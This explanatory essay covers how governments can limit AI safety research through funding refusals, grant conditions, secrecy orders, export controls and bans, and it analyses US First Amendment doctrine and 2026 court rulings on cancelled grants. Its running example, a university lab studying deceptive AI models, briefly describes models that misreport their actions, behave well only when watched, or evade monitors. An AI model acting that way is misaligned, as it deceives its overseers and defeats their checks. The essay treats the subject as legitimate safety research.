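# Government limits on AI safety research: refusing to fund it and forbidding its publication

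## The ways a government can limit AI safety research

AI safety research aims to find, measure and prevent harm from AI systems, including bias, misuse and the loss of human control. Governments fund some of this research and also have legal powers to stop people from doing or publishing it. A researcher who is refused a government grant may still seek other funding, do the work and publish the results, while one under a publication ban may not publish even with funding and usually risks a penalty for trying. People often conflate the two kinds of limit because either can keep research from being read.

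American constitutional law roughly follows that line. Courts give officials wide freedom over what to buy with public money but very little power over what private people may say. The hard cases are those where officials use money to get something they could not simply order. For example, a professor who needs a grant to pay her students may give up a good deal of freedom to keep it.

### Six powers and one laboratory

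A government can limit AI safety research in six main ways, listed here roughly from the one that leaves researchers the most freedom to the one that leaves them the least.

1. Refusing or ending funds: an agency turns down a proposal, or stops paying for one that it had approved.
2. Attaching conditions: an agency pays, provided that the recipient accepts terms about what to study, say or do.
3. Informal pressure: officials ask, warn or threaten without issuing a formal order, a practice that lawyers call jawboning when the aim is to limit speech.
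4. Secrecy orders: the government forbids a researcher to disclose particular information, which is a form of prior restraint (a stop on speech before publication).
5. Export controls: the government requires a licence before anyone sends certain technology, including technical know-how, abroad or shares it with some foreign nationals at home.
6. A ban on the research: the law forbids the activity itself, whoever pays for it and whether or not anyone publishes.

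Suppose a university laboratory has a federal grant to study deceptive behaviour in AI models. Its staff want to know when a model misreports what it has done, or behaves well only while it appears to be under observation. They publish papers and the code for their tests. Sometimes they also train a small model to deceive and release its weights (the learned numbers that make it work, which anyone can copy as a file) so that other groups can test their detection methods on it.

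A government could use all six powers on this laboratory. The funding agency could decline to renew the grant, or renew it on condition that officials see each paper before publication. A ministry official could pressure the dean by telephone. A security agency could order the staff to keep secret a method that lets a model evade its monitors. Export officials could require a licence before the laboratory sends its weights to a colleague overseas. A legislature could make it a crime to train a model to deceive, even for research on detecting deception.

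The list is ordered by what the law leaves open to the researcher, but the practical effects can run in the opposite order. US export rules generally exempt research meant for open publication (the fundamental research exclusion), so they might barely affect a laboratory that would close within months of losing its grant. Officials can also use one power to get the effect of another, for example by withdrawing funding and then setting conditions for its return. Cass Sunstein's *“Our Money or Your Life!” Higher Education and the First Amendment* recounts how three federal agencies announced a pause or termination of funding to Columbia University in March 2025, then set out steps the university had to take before they would negotiate over its financial relationship with the government. According to Eos' *The State of the Science 1 Year On*, Columbia agreed in July to pay $200 million and change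 its hiring and admissions practices in order to recover $400 million.

### Who pays for AI safety research

How much a refusal to fund research hurts depends on whether other money is available. American universities as a whole have little that could replace federal money. The federal government paid for 55 percent of the $117.7 billion they spent on research and development in fiscal 2024, according to *Universities Report 8.1% Growth in R&D Expenditures in FY 2024* (2026) from NCSES, the statistical centre within the National Science Foundation (NSF), a main federal funder of basic research. The share had hardly changed since fiscal 2021, when it was just under 55 percent.

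Computer science, which presumably includes most technical work on AI safety, depends even more on federal funding. Federal agencies covered $2.6 billion of the field's $4.0 billion in spending in fiscal 2024, or about 66 percent. Universities covered another 22 percent from their own funds, businesses about 5 percent, and nonprofit organisations about 3 percent. The survey sorts spending by discipline, not purpose, so it doesn't show how much went to AI safety.

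Federal support has weakened since then. The US government's research budget fell 7.8 percent in real terms in 2025, compared with 2.7 percent across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, according to OECD data in IT-Online's *Digital firms drive surge in business R&D* (2026). *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026) reported that in September 2026, with days left in the fiscal year, the NSF was more than a billion dollars behind on its grants after a period of mass cancellations. By comparison, the NSF financed $7.2 billion of university research in fiscal 2024. A shortfall like that can force a laboratory to close even if no official has formed a view about AI safety.

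Britain, by contrast, has increased funding, at least for AI safety, mainly through the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the most powerful models before their release. The chancellor, Rachel Reeves, pledged it £240 million in the 2025 spending review, Out-Law reported, and the government promised a further £120 million in October 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The part that demonstrably reaches outside researchers is much smaller. The institute's Alignment Project, which funds work on making AI systems behave as their makers intend, had just over £27 million in February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology reported 60 winning projects in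 eight countries and promised a second round for the summer. However, the institute's *The Alignment Project*, on the fund's website, describes applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

A government-managed fund can run partly on company money. This mix matters less to a laboratory in Britain than it would to one in the United States, where the constitutional position depends on whether a government or a private body makes the funding decision.

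Private philanthropy is unusually important in AI safety, and it is growing fast. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate that effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good, spent about $40 million on the subject worldwide in 2019. *AI safety funder bulletin* gives figures for 2026, though its numbers are often best guesses from public information. The adviser Longview Philanthropy had directed a total of $89 million to reducing AI risk between its founding in 2018 and the end of 2025, and that total reached $266 million by June 2026. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, planned to give up to $100 million in 2026, though not all of it for AI. The largest funder in the field by far is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which draws mainly on the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz and is more than doubling its donations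 in 2026. Some of these sums overlap, since funders give through one another, and they pay for training programmes and policy work as well as research.

Foundation money is harder to get than one would expect from the totals. Coefficient Giving and Macroscopic find most of their grantees through their own enquiries, and Macroscopic does not answer most of the proposals it receives. The Long-Term Future Fund takes applications from individuals and makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000, but it has been in a transitional period with possible delays. A laboratory that loses a federal grant therefore has to attract the attention of a few grantmakers with strong views about which research is worth doing, rather than just sending the same proposal to a foundation.

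AI companies are the third source, and the hardest to measure from outside. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate doesn't cover salaries, and we can infer little from it about other firms. The research spending that safety work draws on is growing quickly. Among the large corporate research spenders that the OECD tracks, software and computer services firms raised their research spending by 23 percent in real terms in the first half of 2026, IT-Online reported. The drawback for an independent laboratory is that a company that pays for the study of its own models can also decide which results to release.

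Rich universities can replace some lost government funding themselves. Higher Ed Dive's *Harvard logs $100M surplus despite 20% drop in federal research money* reports that Harvard's federal research revenue fell 19.5 percent in fiscal 2026, to $506 million, and that the university put $400 million of its own money towards $1.2 billion of research activity. Harvard has a $68 billion endowment, and it still laid people off. Every researcher is legally free to continue with other money, but few universities could do what Harvard did.

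### The First Amendment vocabulary

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids federal, state and local government to abridge the freedom of speech, but it does not bind private funders. If the NSF refuses to fund the deception laboratory because the agency's director dislikes the laboratory's conclusions, the laboratory may well have a constitutional claim. It has no such claim against a private foundation that refuses for the same reason.

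A researcher can challenge the government's reason for refusing funding, or the terms on which it offers the money, but has no constitutional right to the money itself. Ronald Kahn's encyclopedia article for MTSU, *Government Funding and Free Speech*, treats the absence of such a right as central to the Supreme Court's cases on funding and speech. The Knight Institute's *Federal Funding and the First Amendment* describes two rules from those cases. Congress may limit the use of its funds to the purpose it intends, which is the principle behind *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), where the Court let the government pay for family planning without abortion counselling. But the government may not deny a benefit on a basis that infringes the applicant's freedom of speech, even when the applicant is not entitled to the benefit. The institute calls the resulting doctrine "confusing and even incoherent",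 which is fair, because nearly every dispute over a grant can be argued under either rule.

Much then depends on why officials made their decision. Suppose the agency doesn't renew the laboratory's grant. The refusal letter might be worded identically in each of three cases. The agency may have run out of money. It may have stopped funding all work on deception in AI models, which lawyers call a subject-matter restriction because it singles out a topic regardless of what anyone says about it. Or it may still fund work on deception, but have dropped this laboratory because its papers reported that models do deceive, while a rival that found nothing alarming kept its grant. That is viewpoint discrimination, the unequal treatment of speakers on the same topic because of the opinions they express.

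Grant programmes have to choose subjects. A fund for cancer research excludes astronomy, and nobody thinks this silences astronomers. Excluding a viewpoint is different. Sunstein considers it relatively clear that the federal government generally may not discriminate by viewpoint in its funding decisions, for example by opening a programme to all faculty research except work that is right of centre. He considers it equally clear that the government may generally say what it wishes when it speaks for itself, so an official who declares fears about AI to be overblown has not violated anyone's rights by saying so. Topics that interest mainly one side are harder to classify. An agency that refuses to fund any research on human loss of control over AI has formally excluded a subject, but most people who propose such research think the danger is worth taking seriously, so the exclusion falls almost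 entirely on people with that view.

When the government regulates what people say with their own money, even a rule based only on subject matter usually triggers strict scrutiny, the most demanding test that American courts apply. The government must prove that it has a compelling interest, such as national security, and that its rule is narrowly tailored to that interest, which for speech generally means that no less restrictive rule would serve it. Most rules fail this test. A statute that banned publishing findings about deceptive models would have to pass it, but an agency's decision to fund other topics ordinarily would not. The two sides in a grant dispute therefore fight hard over whether the case concerns spending or regulation.

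A facial challenge attacks a rule as written and asks the court to strike it down for everyone. An as-applied challenge accepts that the rule may be valid in general but attacks its use against a particular person. Facial challenges are much harder to win. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld on its face a law that told the federal arts agency to consider "general standards of decency" in awarding grants. The Court left open what would happen if an artist could show that the agency had used the standard to punish a point of view. A laboratory that lost a facial challenge to a vague rule about "ideological" AI research could still bring an as-applied challenge, with evidence of how officials had treated its own proposal.

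The other term is preliminary injunction, a court order that stops the government from acting while the lawsuit goes on. To get one, the laboratory must show that it is likely to win, that it would suffer harm a later judgment could not repair, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favour the order. The judge predicts the outcome without finally deciding the case, so an order reported as having "blocked" a policy may be overturned on appeal a month later. The order can still matter more to a laboratory than the final judgment, because the lawsuit may outlast a three-year grant and the doctoral students may have found other jobs by the time it ends.

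## When a government may decline to fund research

Most refusals to fund research raise no constitutional question. An agency ranks the proposals, funds as many as it can afford and turns down the others. The US government has argued that an agency is equally free to drop a project because officials dislike the view it advances. The Supreme Court accepted part of that argument decades ago, but three lower courts rejected the rest in 2026.

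### The argument for free choice

The argument runs like this:

1. Public money for research is limited, and more people ask for it than the government can pay.
2. Officials therefore have to choose, and they cannot choose without judging which work is worth doing.
3. A researcher who gets no grant may still do the research and publish it with someone else's money.
4. The First Amendment protects people against laws that abridge their speech, and declining to pay for speech does not abridge it.
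5. So officials may decline to fund research for reasons that would be unlawful as grounds for banning it.

Grant agencies clearly cannot fund every application, so they have to choose. Sauer, Shumate and colleagues give figures for two agencies in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the Justice Department's August 2026 request for a Supreme Court hearing. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds work in fields such as history and philosophy, pays for about 900 of the 5,700 applications it receives each year, and the NSF pays for roughly 10,000 of 50,000. Congress gave both agencies very broad purposes, so officials have to decide for themselves what most deserves the money.

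The idea that the government can decline to fund speech without restricting it comes from *Regan v. Taxation With Representation* (1983). Charities could not do substantial lobbying with tax-deductible donations, but veterans' organisations could. A nonprofit group that wanted to lobby on tax policy argued that this burdened its speech. The Supreme Court disagreed because Congress had only declined to subsidise the lobbying, which the group could still pay for with donations that earned no tax break. The Court also accepted the exception for veterans' organisations because Congress was rewarding veterans for their service, not for anything they said.

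*Rust v. Sullivan*, the 1991 case on family planning clinics, extended the idea to a rule that looked much more like taking sides. Federal regulations barred the funded projects from counselling patients about abortion, referring them for one or advocating it, but allowed them to encourage patients to carry a pregnancy to term. The Court held that the government had "merely chosen to fund one activity to the exclusion of the other". It noted that Congress could set up the National Endowment for Democracy to encourage democracy abroad without also having to fund a programme for communism or fascism.

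Justice Antonin Scalia made the strongest form of this argument in *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998). The arts agency had funded exhibitions that included homoerotic photographs and a photograph of a crucifix immersed in urine. After a public outcry, Congress added the decency standard to the law governing the agency. Scalia thought the standard favoured some viewpoints over others but was perfectly constitutional. He wrote that it is "the very business of government to favor and disfavor points of view", and that this is the main reason for electing the people who run it. Only Justice Clarence Thomas joined his opinion. The other justices who upheld the law did so on narrower grounds.

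The weak point is the assumption that researchers can find other funding, which is often unrealistic because most university research in computer science is federally funded. The government's answer, as Sauer and colleagues put it, is that ending a subsidy may well reduce an activity without suppressing it. They cite a 1988 case holding that Congress could deny food stamps to striking workers without violating their right to associate. That answer seems right when officials cut funding for some other reason. It is much less convincing when they cut it in order to reduce the activity, and the Court's limits on the government's choice of what to fund mostly concern purpose.

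### Where the freedom stops

In *Rosenberger v. University of Virginia* (1995), a public university paid the printing bills of student publications but refused to pay for a Christian newspaper. The university argued that it needed discretion because money was scarce. The Court held that scarcity did not excuse discrimination by viewpoint, since the university had set up its fund to encourage a diversity of views from private speakers. A university that cannot fund every student paper may choose among them by quality or order of application, but not by the opinions they express.

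The Court pulled back somewhat in *Finley*. The majority held that a competitive arts programme differs from a fund open to all student groups, because the arts agency has to judge excellence and reject most applicants. But it said the case would be different if the agency turned its subsidies into "a penalty on disfavored viewpoints". Even in handing out subsidies, the government may not "aim at the suppression of dangerous ideas", the majority wrote, quoting *Regan*, which established the freedom not to subsidise speech and also supplied the main exception to it.

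The Court applied the exception against Congress in *Legal Services Corporation v. Velazquez* (2001). Congress had funded legal aid for poor people but barred the funded lawyers from challenging existing welfare law. A lawyer could argue that an office had miscalculated a client's benefits, but not that the statute behind the calculation was unconstitutional. The Court struck down the restriction because a legal aid lawyer speaks for her client, often against the government, so officials could not treat her arguments as their own. The Court added that where private speech is involved, even the original decision to fund must not aim to suppress ideas the government finds inconvenient.

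The Volokh Conspiracy's *First Amendment Likely Precludes Trump Administration's Canceling DEI-Promoting Contracts, Ninth Circuit Rules* (2026) explains that the government can pay for a programme that promotes recycling or military enlistment without also funding the opposing view. But it cannot open a funding programme to everyone and then exclude people for their views, for instance by denying the charitable tax deduction to pro-Israel groups. Research grants do not fit neatly into either category. Anyone qualified may apply, as with the tax deduction, but officials choose which applicants to fund, and the purpose is usually as broad as "support good science". Edwards (2025), in *Federal Funding Restrictions, Academic Research, and the First Amendment*, calls the area a "doctrinal quagmire".

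### When the government speaks for itself

The government may take sides in its own speech, so it may also pay private people to deliver its message. Lawyers call this the government speech doctrine. The Supreme Court later used it to explain *Rust*, reasoning that the clinics' staff were conveying the government's information about its own programme. If the doctrine covered research grants, officials could favour any view they liked when awarding them.

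A department that hires a university to write the official guide on testing AI models for deception can dictate every sentence and drop an author who disagrees with its policy. A laboratory with a federal grant to study deceptive models is in a different position, because its staff decide what to test, report what they find, and publish under their own names. Papers from NSF grants carry a standard disclaimer that the opinions are the authors' own and do not necessarily reflect the agency's views. That disclaimer would be hard to reconcile with a claim in court that the papers are the government's own speech.

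Outside experts also do much of the choosing. At the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), peer reviewers, staff and a council of private citizens review proposals before they reach the chair, who has historically accepted the council's recommendation more than 90 percent of the time. McMahon (2026) describes this process in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, a ruling on cancelled NEH grants. The judge found that the agency had not exercised the editorial control that marks government speech, according to MTSU's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

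The exception still worries academics because its limits are unclear. Edwards quotes the law professor Caroline Mala Corbin, who fears that courts will classify contested speech as the government's own, which would let officials "eliminate competing viewpoints entirely". Officials could try this with AI by describing an ordinary research programme as a campaign for a national position on AI risk. A court would then have to decide whether the grantees were delivering a government message or doing research that officials had only labelled as one.

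### The University of California case

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, issued the fullest ruling on these questions in *Thakur v. Trump* on 26 May 2026. The case began with executive orders that President Trump signed in January and February 2025, two of which directed agencies to eliminate "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), including in grants.

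In April 2025 the NEH, the NSF and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sent form letters to the University of California, Berkeley, ending research grants without discussing the research. The EPA wrote that each grant "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities", and the NSF used almost the same words. The NEH explained that it was moving its money "in a new direction in furtherance of the President's agenda".

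Officials had found many of the grants by searching for words. The NSF described its method as "keyword searches and analytics", and the pattern of cancellations suggested that the keywords included "equity", "diversity", "inclusion" and "justice". The method produced some odd results. CalMatters' *U.S. Supreme Court rejects Trump's effort to impose DEI policies* (2026) reported that, according to the researchers' lawyers, one cancelled project was called "Effects of Leaf Diversity on Aquatic Insect Colonizer Diversity".

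Six researchers, including a physician studying the health effects of wildfire smoke and the editor of the Mark Twain Project, sued in June 2025. Judge Rita Lin of the federal trial court granted a preliminary injunction that restored the grants. She divided the researchers into two overlapping classes, those who had lost grants through form letters that gave no specific explanation and those who had lost them because of the DEI orders. On appeal, only the second class kept its injunction.

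The government did not dispute that the agencies had cancelled the second class's grants because of views that officials perceived in them. It argued that it had only stopped funding "DEI programs", and that *Rust* allowed this. The Ninth Circuit replied that creating or ending a programme is different from penalising disfavoured views within one. The agencies had left the programmes that funded these researchers open and cancelled individual grants, regardless of programme. In the judges' view, the government could invoke *Rust* only by calling each grant a "program".

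The first of the government's two counter-arguments was that viewpoint neutrality doesn't apply to competitive grants, since *Finley* had distinguished the arts agency's selective awards from the student fund in *Rosenberger*. The judges answered that the important difference was what each group had challenged, not whether the grants were competitive. The artists in *Finley* had challenged a rule as written, while the California researchers were challenging decisions to cancel particular grants.

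This is the weakest part of the opinion. Sauer and colleagues could quote *Finley* against it almost word for word, because the justices wrote there that the competitive process did distinguish the two cases. They also objected that a funding criterion cannot be lawful or unlawful depending on how a plaintiff later frames the lawsuit. But the government's reading also has a problem. Competition gives officials more room but not unlimited room, since every grant in *Finley* was competitive and the justices still warned that the agency could not use those grants to penalise disfavoured views.

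The second counter-argument was that the Constitution limits funding decisions only when officials use the money to control what recipients say outside the funded project. The standard example is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), in which the government had required funded groups to adopt a policy against prostitution. The California researchers remained free to say anything they liked on their own time. The judges agreed that this was a limit but denied that it was the only one. Their precedents are stronger on this point, because both involved speech that public money would pay for. The newspaper in *Rosenberger* wanted the university to cover its printing costs, and the legal aid lawyers in *Velazquez* wanted to make arguments in the cases the government was funding.

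Sauer and colleagues make two further points that are harder to answer. The Biden administration favoured projects on racial equity in science education, and so disfavoured projects that argued for colour-blind teaching. If that was lawful, they ask, why may the next president not reverse it? They also suppose a president who tells every agency to stop funding grants that advocate racial superiority. Hardly anyone would call that unconstitutional, even where a grant met its programme's formal criteria. On the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, officials could presumably write such an exclusion into each programme's terms, or leave reviewers to reject the proposals on merit. But it isn't obvious why writing the exclusion into every programme should be constitutionally safer than a mass cancellation.

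The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 16 November 2026, without comment or noted dissent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court turns down Trump's plan to cut off UC research grants* (2026). The refusal leaves the ruling in force but does not mean the justices agree with it. Claudia Polsky, a lawyer for the researchers, told CalMatters that other courts were "not technically bound" by the ruling but would probably find it persuasive. The ruling is also only a prediction that the researchers are likely to win, and the lawsuit continues. The NSF and NEH grants at stake had about $59 million left. The EPA has agreed to restore $19 million in a settlement, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Supreme Court declines Trump bid to revive DEI research funding cuts* (2026).

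The evidence of motive has become stronger since the appeal. Agencies including the NSF confirmed in court documents that they had cut grants because they "expressed, or were presumed to express, viewpoints disfavored by the Administration", Higher Ed Dive reported. In July 2026 the agencies signed statements admitting that they had screened grants by keyword, according to CalMatters' *White House admits it used keywords to kill billions* (2026). On that basis, the researchers' lawyers have asked Judge Lin to decide the case without a trial.

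Other circuits may disagree. When the Justice Department filed its petition, appeals in related funding disputes were pending in the First, Second, Seventh and District of Columbia Circuits, and the Fourth Circuit had already thrown out a Maryland judge's injunction in a case about diversity programmes.

### Why many grantees still lose

The class that lost its injunction did so because of a Supreme Court order in *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association* (August 2025). In that case, a trial judge had struck down both the agency's policy directives and the grant terminations that followed from them. The Supreme Court left the ruling on the directives in place for the time being but suspended the ruling that restored the grants, because the trial court probably had no power to make it.

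Nobody can sue the United States without its consent. The Administrative Procedure Act gives that consent for complaints that an agency acted unlawfully, which includes acting arbitrarily, but not for contract claims presented as such complaints. Under the Tucker Act, contract claims against the government go to the Court of Federal Claims, a specialised court that can generally award money but cannot order an agency to reinstate a grant. The Supreme Court treated a challenge to a grant termination as a contract claim because the plaintiffs were in effect asking the government to pay what the grant had promised.

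The researchers with the unexplained form letters had argued that the agencies acted arbitrarily, so the Ninth Circuit held that their claim probably belonged in the claims court. They replied that they were not parties to any contract, because universities sign the grant agreements and professors only do the work. The judges pointed out that some plaintiffs in the medical research case had been in the same position. Professors with valid complaints could be left without a federal court to hear them, because the claims court might turn them away too, as Judge Morgan Christen acknowledged in a separate opinion. She noted that the law does not guarantee every plaintiff a federal court.

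The constitutional claim survived because it doesn't rest on the grant agreement. As a result, a scientist whose agency cancelled her grant for no reason is in a worse legal position than one whose agency said it disliked her opinions. This gives an administration an incentive to put less in writing when it cancels research it dislikes.

### Two other rulings from 2026

The NEH had also cancelled many grants outside California, and the people who chose them left extensive written records. On 7 May 2026, McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled on the termination of more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting office, had begun searching the grants for keywords before they met the agency's leaders. They used ChatGPT to generate explanations of why projects counted as DEI, overruled the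 acting chair when he tried to save some grants, and sent the termination notices under his name. They also added a grant for Holocaust education at a Catholic university to the list, though the chair testified that he did not think it had anything to do with DEI.

McMahon held that the terminations violated the First Amendment and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. She also held that terminating grants because the Biden administration had awarded them was discrimination by political association. The government tried to blame any viewpoint discrimination on ChatGPT. According to MTSU, McMahon compared this argument to Flip Wilson's line "The devil made me do it". She kept the case in her own court because she found that it involved more than broken contracts. Unlike the California ruling, hers is a final judgment with a permanent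 injunction, although the government has appealed.

The third case did not involve research, but it shows how much the president's power differs from that of Congress. In May 2025 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop funding National Public Radio (NPR) and the Public Broadcasting Service (PBS), whose news coverage he considered biased. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held the order unconstitutional in *National Public Radio, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). The government admitted that the order was based on viewpoint but cited *Rust* in its defence. Judge Randolph Moss answered that *Rust* was about keeping a programme to the purpose Congress had given it. This order covered all programmes, including arts grants for NPR's music, and excluded two named speakers because of what they had said. The government could not cite a case in which a court had upheld anything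 like it.

The broadcasters nevertheless lost most of the money. Much of their federal support had come through the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, and in July 2025 Congress, at the president's request, took back the corporation's funding for the next two years. The corporation has since dissolved, which made the broadcasters' claims about it moot. A court can stop officials from excluding one speaker from a funding programme, but this does little for the speaker if the whole programme ends.

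### Three ways to defund AI safety research

Suppose an agency funds the laboratory studying deceptive models through an AI safety programme, then ends the whole programme. Under the Ninth Circuit's distinction, this is the easy case for the government, because nobody gets the money, whatever their views on AI. *Velazquez* leaves a little room for a claim that officials closed the programme to suppress an idea, but none of the 2026 rulings went that far. The laboratory would have a better argument if Congress had ordered the agency to spend money on this subject. CalMatters reported that the California researchers make a similar argument, that the agencies failed to spend research funds as Congress required. The university might also have a contract claim for what the agency still owed on the grant.

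An agency might instead keep the programme but fund only applicants who think that catastrophic risk from AI is overstated. This would be viewpoint discrimination on almost any reading of the cases, and it may be unlawful even on the government's own theory. Sauer and colleagues defended the California cancellations by stressing that no one had lost a grant over opinions expressed "on their own time and dime". An agency that chose applicants for their beliefs rather than their proposed work would lose that defence. The government could still hire people to write pamphlets arguing that the fears are exaggerated, since that would be its own speech.

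An agency could reach nearly the same result more quietly through its reviewers. They may reject a proposal because they find its premise implausible, just as the arts agency may reject a bad painting. If most reviewers doubt that AI could escape human control, most proposals about loss of control will score badly, and the laboratory will struggle to show that anything improper happened. It would have a much stronger case if a political appointee had rejected a proposal that the reviewers scored highly. The New York judge could see that kind of interference in the NEH's emails and spreadsheets.

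The hardest version resembles what the agencies actually did. The agency keeps its programme, which has a broader name such as "trustworthy AI", but cancels every grant whose text contains the word "safety". The deception laboratory would lose its grant, but so would an engineer working on safety-critical software for trains, and perhaps a sceptic whose project sets out to show that safety worries are exaggerated.

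That breadth helps both sides. The government would argue that a search can't be aimed at an opinion if it also cancels sceptics' grants. The laboratory would answer that the agencies in the California case cancelled a study of leaves, and the court still found that the cancellations as a whole targeted a viewpoint. Officials need only have meant to target a view, even if they did it inaccurately, so the laboratory needs evidence of their intent, such as an executive order, an email or a speech. Without it, the laboratory can claim only that the agency's method was arbitrary, and since August 2025 that claim has probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims.

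### Is "AI safety" a topic or a view?

The government did not contest the point about viewpoint in the California case, and the Ninth Circuit thought it could not have. Citing dictionary definitions, the judges wrote that DEI and "environmental justice" are "inherently directional" because they convey the view that excluding historically disadvantaged groups is undesirable. None of the three 2026 rulings considered "AI safety", so any answer about that term has to come from applying their reasoning.

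Taken literally, the test would make cancelling almost any applied research viewpoint discrimination, since "safety" conveys the view that harm is undesirable and "cancer research" conveys the view that cancer is. The test makes more sense if a label counts as a view only when it commits people to one side of a live disagreement. Many Americans reject DEI as a goal, but nobody argues that AI systems should injure their users.

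By that standard AI safety is a topic, because research in the field can support different conclusions about the danger. The deception laboratory might find that models rarely deceive anyone, and a researcher who thinks the danger is mostly hype can apply to the same programme to try to show it. An agency that prefers to spend the money on battery research is choosing a different topic without taking a side on AI risk.

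*Rosenberger* complicates this. The university believed it had excluded a subject, religion, but the Court concluded that it had excluded people who wanted to write about ordinary subjects from a religious perspective. Safety can also be a perspective on another subject. A proposal to build a medical chatbot is about medicine, and its section on how the chatbot could harm patients adds a safety perspective. An agency that funds medical chatbots but cancels those whose designers discuss harm has excluded a perspective on an eligible subject. This is another reason the keyword search is more vulnerable than closing the programme.

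"AI safety" names a field of research, but people in politics also use it for those who think advanced AI could be catastrophic and want the government to slow it down. If an order told agencies to stop funding "AI safety ideology", its wording would establish that the government was targeting a viewpoint. The California ruling was based on the views that officials perceived in the grants, and the researchers did not have to prove that they held those views.

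Refusing to fund research on narrower topics such as "loss of control" and "existential risk" is harder to defend as a choice of subject, because few sceptics apply to study them. The more a label describes a goal that one side of a political dispute rejects, the easier it is to call it a viewpoint. One example is combating misinformation, which the NSF said in 2025 it would no longer support research on. Still, an agency that kept funding work on AI bias and fraud while cancelling everything on loss of control would have a respectable argument under current case law that it had chosen among subjects. A laboratory that lost its funding would have to show that officials chose those subjects because of who studies them.

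## Conditions attached to grants, contracts and jobs

An agency that dislikes a line of research can award the grant with a restrictive term instead of refusing it. For example, a clause might bar a laboratory studying deceptive models from spending the grant on one topic, or from publishing without permission. Such a term is an unconstitutional condition if it makes the recipient give up a constitutional right in return for a public benefit.

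Courts allow some of these conditions and strike down others, because the arguments for and against them both have some force. The argument for them is that nobody has to take a grant, and people often agree to keep quiet for pay, as engineers do when they sign a company's confidentiality agreement. A laboratory offered money with a bad clause attached seems no worse off than one offered nothing. The usual reply is that a government free to buy up rights could use contracts to impose restrictions that it may not impose by statute, and that the people who depend on it most would accept them for the least money.

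### The line the Supreme Court drew in 2013

The leading case is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society*. In 2003 Congress set aside billions of dollars to fight HIV/AIDS abroad, with two conditions. Recipients could not use the money to promote prostitution, and any organisation receiving it had to have a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Several aid groups challenged only the second condition. They did not want to defend prostitution, but they worked with prostitutes and feared that a public pledge would drive these people away. They also feared having to censor what they said at conferences they paid for themselves.

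The Court ruled for them by six votes to two. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the government may specify the activities it wants to pay for, but may not use the money to regulate speech "outside the contours of the program itself". The ban on spending federal money to promote prostitution was permitted, but the pledge was not, because a group that has professed a belief to get a grant cannot drop that belief when it spends its own money.

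The government had offered to let a group keep its federal programme neutral on prostitution or opposed to it, and express other views through a separate affiliate. Roberts thought this useless when the condition is a statement of belief. If the affiliate is clearly distinct, the group still can't express its own views, and if it isn't, the group looks hypocritical.

Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, thought the pledge was a sensible way for an agency to choose partners who share its aims. He wrote that a federal programme to encourage healthy eating need not be run by the "American Gourmet Society", which has nothing against healthy food but does not insist on it. He also argued that nobody would object if officials declined to distribute humanitarian aid through Hamas, however efficiently it delivered welfare.

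That argument works better for some programmes than for others. A government running a campaign has good reason to want people who believe in it, but the purpose of research is to find something out. A laboratory that has committed in advance to a position on deceptive models is less useful for that.

Roberts conceded that the line he had drawn was "hardly clear", partly because officials can always redefine the programme to include the condition. An agency could announce a fund for "AI research by institutions that reject alarmism" and say that the belief is part of what it is buying. The Court answered, borrowing from its earlier legal aid case, that the First Amendment can't be reduced to a semantic exercise. That rules out the crudest relabelling but gives a judge little help with close cases, such as a clause on what a laboratory may say about results the grant paid for.

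The protection also does not cover the American groups' legally separate foreign affiliates. When the same dispute returned to the Court in 2020, the justices held that these affiliates had no First Amendment rights, so Congress could require the pledge from them. The government could presumably require a British partner of the deception laboratory to accept a term that the laboratory itself could refuse.

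### The artificial-heart contract

The decision closest to AI safety research is much older and comes from a single trial judge. Around 1990 the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a federal medical agency, chose Stanford University for a five-year contract, worth about $1.5 million, to study an artificial heart device. A confidentiality clause required the researchers to give the contracting officer 45 days' notice before releasing certain findings, and barred release if the officer objected. The clause covered preliminary results that might lead people to "erroneous conclusions" dangerous to public health, and results that might have "adverse effects on the Federal agency".

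Stanford refused the clause, the institute turned to another university that would accept it, and Stanford sued. Judge Harold Greene of the federal trial court in Washington ruled for Stanford in *Board of Trustees of Stanford University v. Sullivan* (1991).

The government relied on *Rust*, the family planning case, which the Supreme Court had decided only months earlier. Greene distinguished it on two grounds. First, the clinic staff in *Rust* could say what they liked about abortion outside the federally funded project, but Stanford's scientists could not discuss their findings at any time or in any place. Second, the justices in *Rust* had treated universities as a special case. The Climate Science Legal Defense Fund, which represents scientists in legal disputes, quotes their statement that universities are "so fundamental to the functioning of our society" that the usual rules against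 vague and overbroad speech restrictions still limit the conditions officials may attach to their funding.

The clause was vague. Almost any early result might lead someone to an erroneous conclusion, and officials would decide what harmed their own agency. Greene warned that the government's reading of *Rust* would be "an invitation to government censorship wherever public funds flow".

Other courts don't have to follow Greene's ruling, because he was a trial judge, and later Supreme Court decisions have both strengthened and weakened it. The 2013 decision supports his main idea, that a funder may not control what recipients say outside the funded project. But the government could now argue that the heart data is what it paid for, since the data would not exist without the contract, and that a rule about discussing the data therefore applies only to the project itself.

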